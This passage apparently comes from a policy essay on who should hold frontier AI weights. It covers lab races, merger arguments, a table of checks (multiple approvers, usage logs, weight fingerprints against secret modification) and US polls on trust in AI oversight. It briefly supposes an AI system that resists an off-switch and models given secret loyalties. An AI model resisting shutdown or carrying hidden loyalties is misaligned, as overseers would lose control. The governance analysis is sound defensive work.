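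Gan finds that, in theory, the race would also end if every lab published its discoveries immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each lab would bear all the danger it added. But in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign developers could also use what they publish.

Forethought's case against a merger also depends on two weak premises, that governments could restrain competing companies and that they could help several of them protect their weights. By December 2026 no binding American rule limited the pace of research, and outside assessments placed security at OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the level needed to stop cybercrime syndicates. Both premises look weaker than they did in 2024, although a merged project might have done no better.

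The premise that a powerful project could ignore its own checks looks stronger. In 2026 officials restricted frontier models without a new law and kept their testing framework secret, while several developers were still competing. A government that owned the only frontier project would have far more to hide, and fewer outsiders could discover it. A binding rule for several companies is therefore better than a merger wherever a government can enforce the rule. The case for a merger becomes much stronger if such a rule fails and the danger is near the top of Gan's range.

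### Checks on whoever holds the weights

Forethought proposes checks that could apply before anyone attempts a coup. Their value depends on who the controller is.

| Check | Where it works best | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve high-stakes uses | State or international custody, with approvers from different institutions | A company whose chief executive appoints the approvers |
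| Published rules for model behavior | Companies whose customers and rivals can test the model | A secret state project, or open weights that anyone can retrain |
| Access for legislatures and courts | Companies and state projects in a working democracy | A state where one party controls every branch, or an international body with no legislature above it |
| Logs of who uses the model and for what | Any hosted model, if outsiders keep a copy of the logs | Open weights, or a controller that can edit the logs |
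| Limits on secret modification | Several developers of similar ability, whose experts can audit one another | The only frontier project, since nobody outside has equally good tools |
| Several suppliers for military AI | Competing companies | A single project, where it is impossible |

Requiring several approvers restores some of the protection that soldiers used to provide. For example, large groups of autonomous weapons might act only after several senior officials agree, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so a general would still need their cooperation. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that works even if the AI system does not obey it.

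The rules for models need to go further than obeying the law, because giving a model a secret loyalty may be legal. A company could train its models to refuse to help anyone do that or get around the company's security. Outsiders would then have to test whether the models refused. These rules could make a model less useful in ambiguous cases, such as a constitutional crisis in which each side claims the law supports it.

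To prevent anyone from secretly modifying a model, its developer can have several people review the training code and assign different stages of training to different teams. It can also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, which would reveal any later change. The fingerprint would not reveal tampering that happened before the weights were finished, so auditors would also need access to the training data, the code and its change history.

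Lawmakers from all the main parties should know what the best models can do, including those that a company uses only internally, but they do not need copies of the weights to know this. Forethought proposes that developers share abilities selectively, making help with strategy widely available and offering hacking ability first to the people who protect critical systems. Several public bodies would oversee military research without publishing its results.

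Forethought also hoped contracts would restrain governments, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests this protection is fairly weak. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but the government penalized it for doing so and could look for a more compliant supplier. Contracts would be a better check if every major developer insisted on the same terms, or if Congress wrote those terms into law.

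A determined leader could remove many of these checks. They might still prevent most coup attempts if, as Forethought expects, many potential plotters would act only when they saw an easy opportunity. Officials and companies would have to adopt the checks before a model was capable enough to help with a coup, because whoever controlled that model would then have the means and motive to oppose them.

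### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans want oversight of powerful AI but disagree about who should provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), reports on a survey of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was for a responsible body to oversee the most capable systems, 78 percent gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, including 48 percent who gave a 10.

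Another survey question was whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, which is close to asking who should control the weights. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose a named option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

Each extra point of concern for oversight, on a ten-point scale, raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above" by about 23 percent (*e*^0.208 ≈ 1.23). Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent, so a frightening Chinese advance might move opinion towards state custody. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it important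 for the United States to lead in AI.

More recent polls show little trust in either companies or the government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that voters in June feared large technology companies more than big government. But CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found widespread doubt about government policy. An NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) covered in March found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends on party, so it may change with the next president.

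In another poll by Fox News, 28 percent of respondents said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent chose Congress and 11 percent chose the president. That is a poor result for any plan to give the president command of the only frontier model, although the question was about oversight in general and did not mention nationalization.

Public ownership is more popular than these answers might suggest. Verasight (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults that June, and 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to TechRadar. 48 percent of Republicans were in favor even when the question named Senator Sanders. A CNBC poll, which Opinion Today (2026) listed in July, found voters wary of government ownership of companies. The two results may be compatible, since people can want a share of the profits without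 wanting officials to run the business. None of these polls included a question on whether a fund should be able to use its votes to decide who may run a model.
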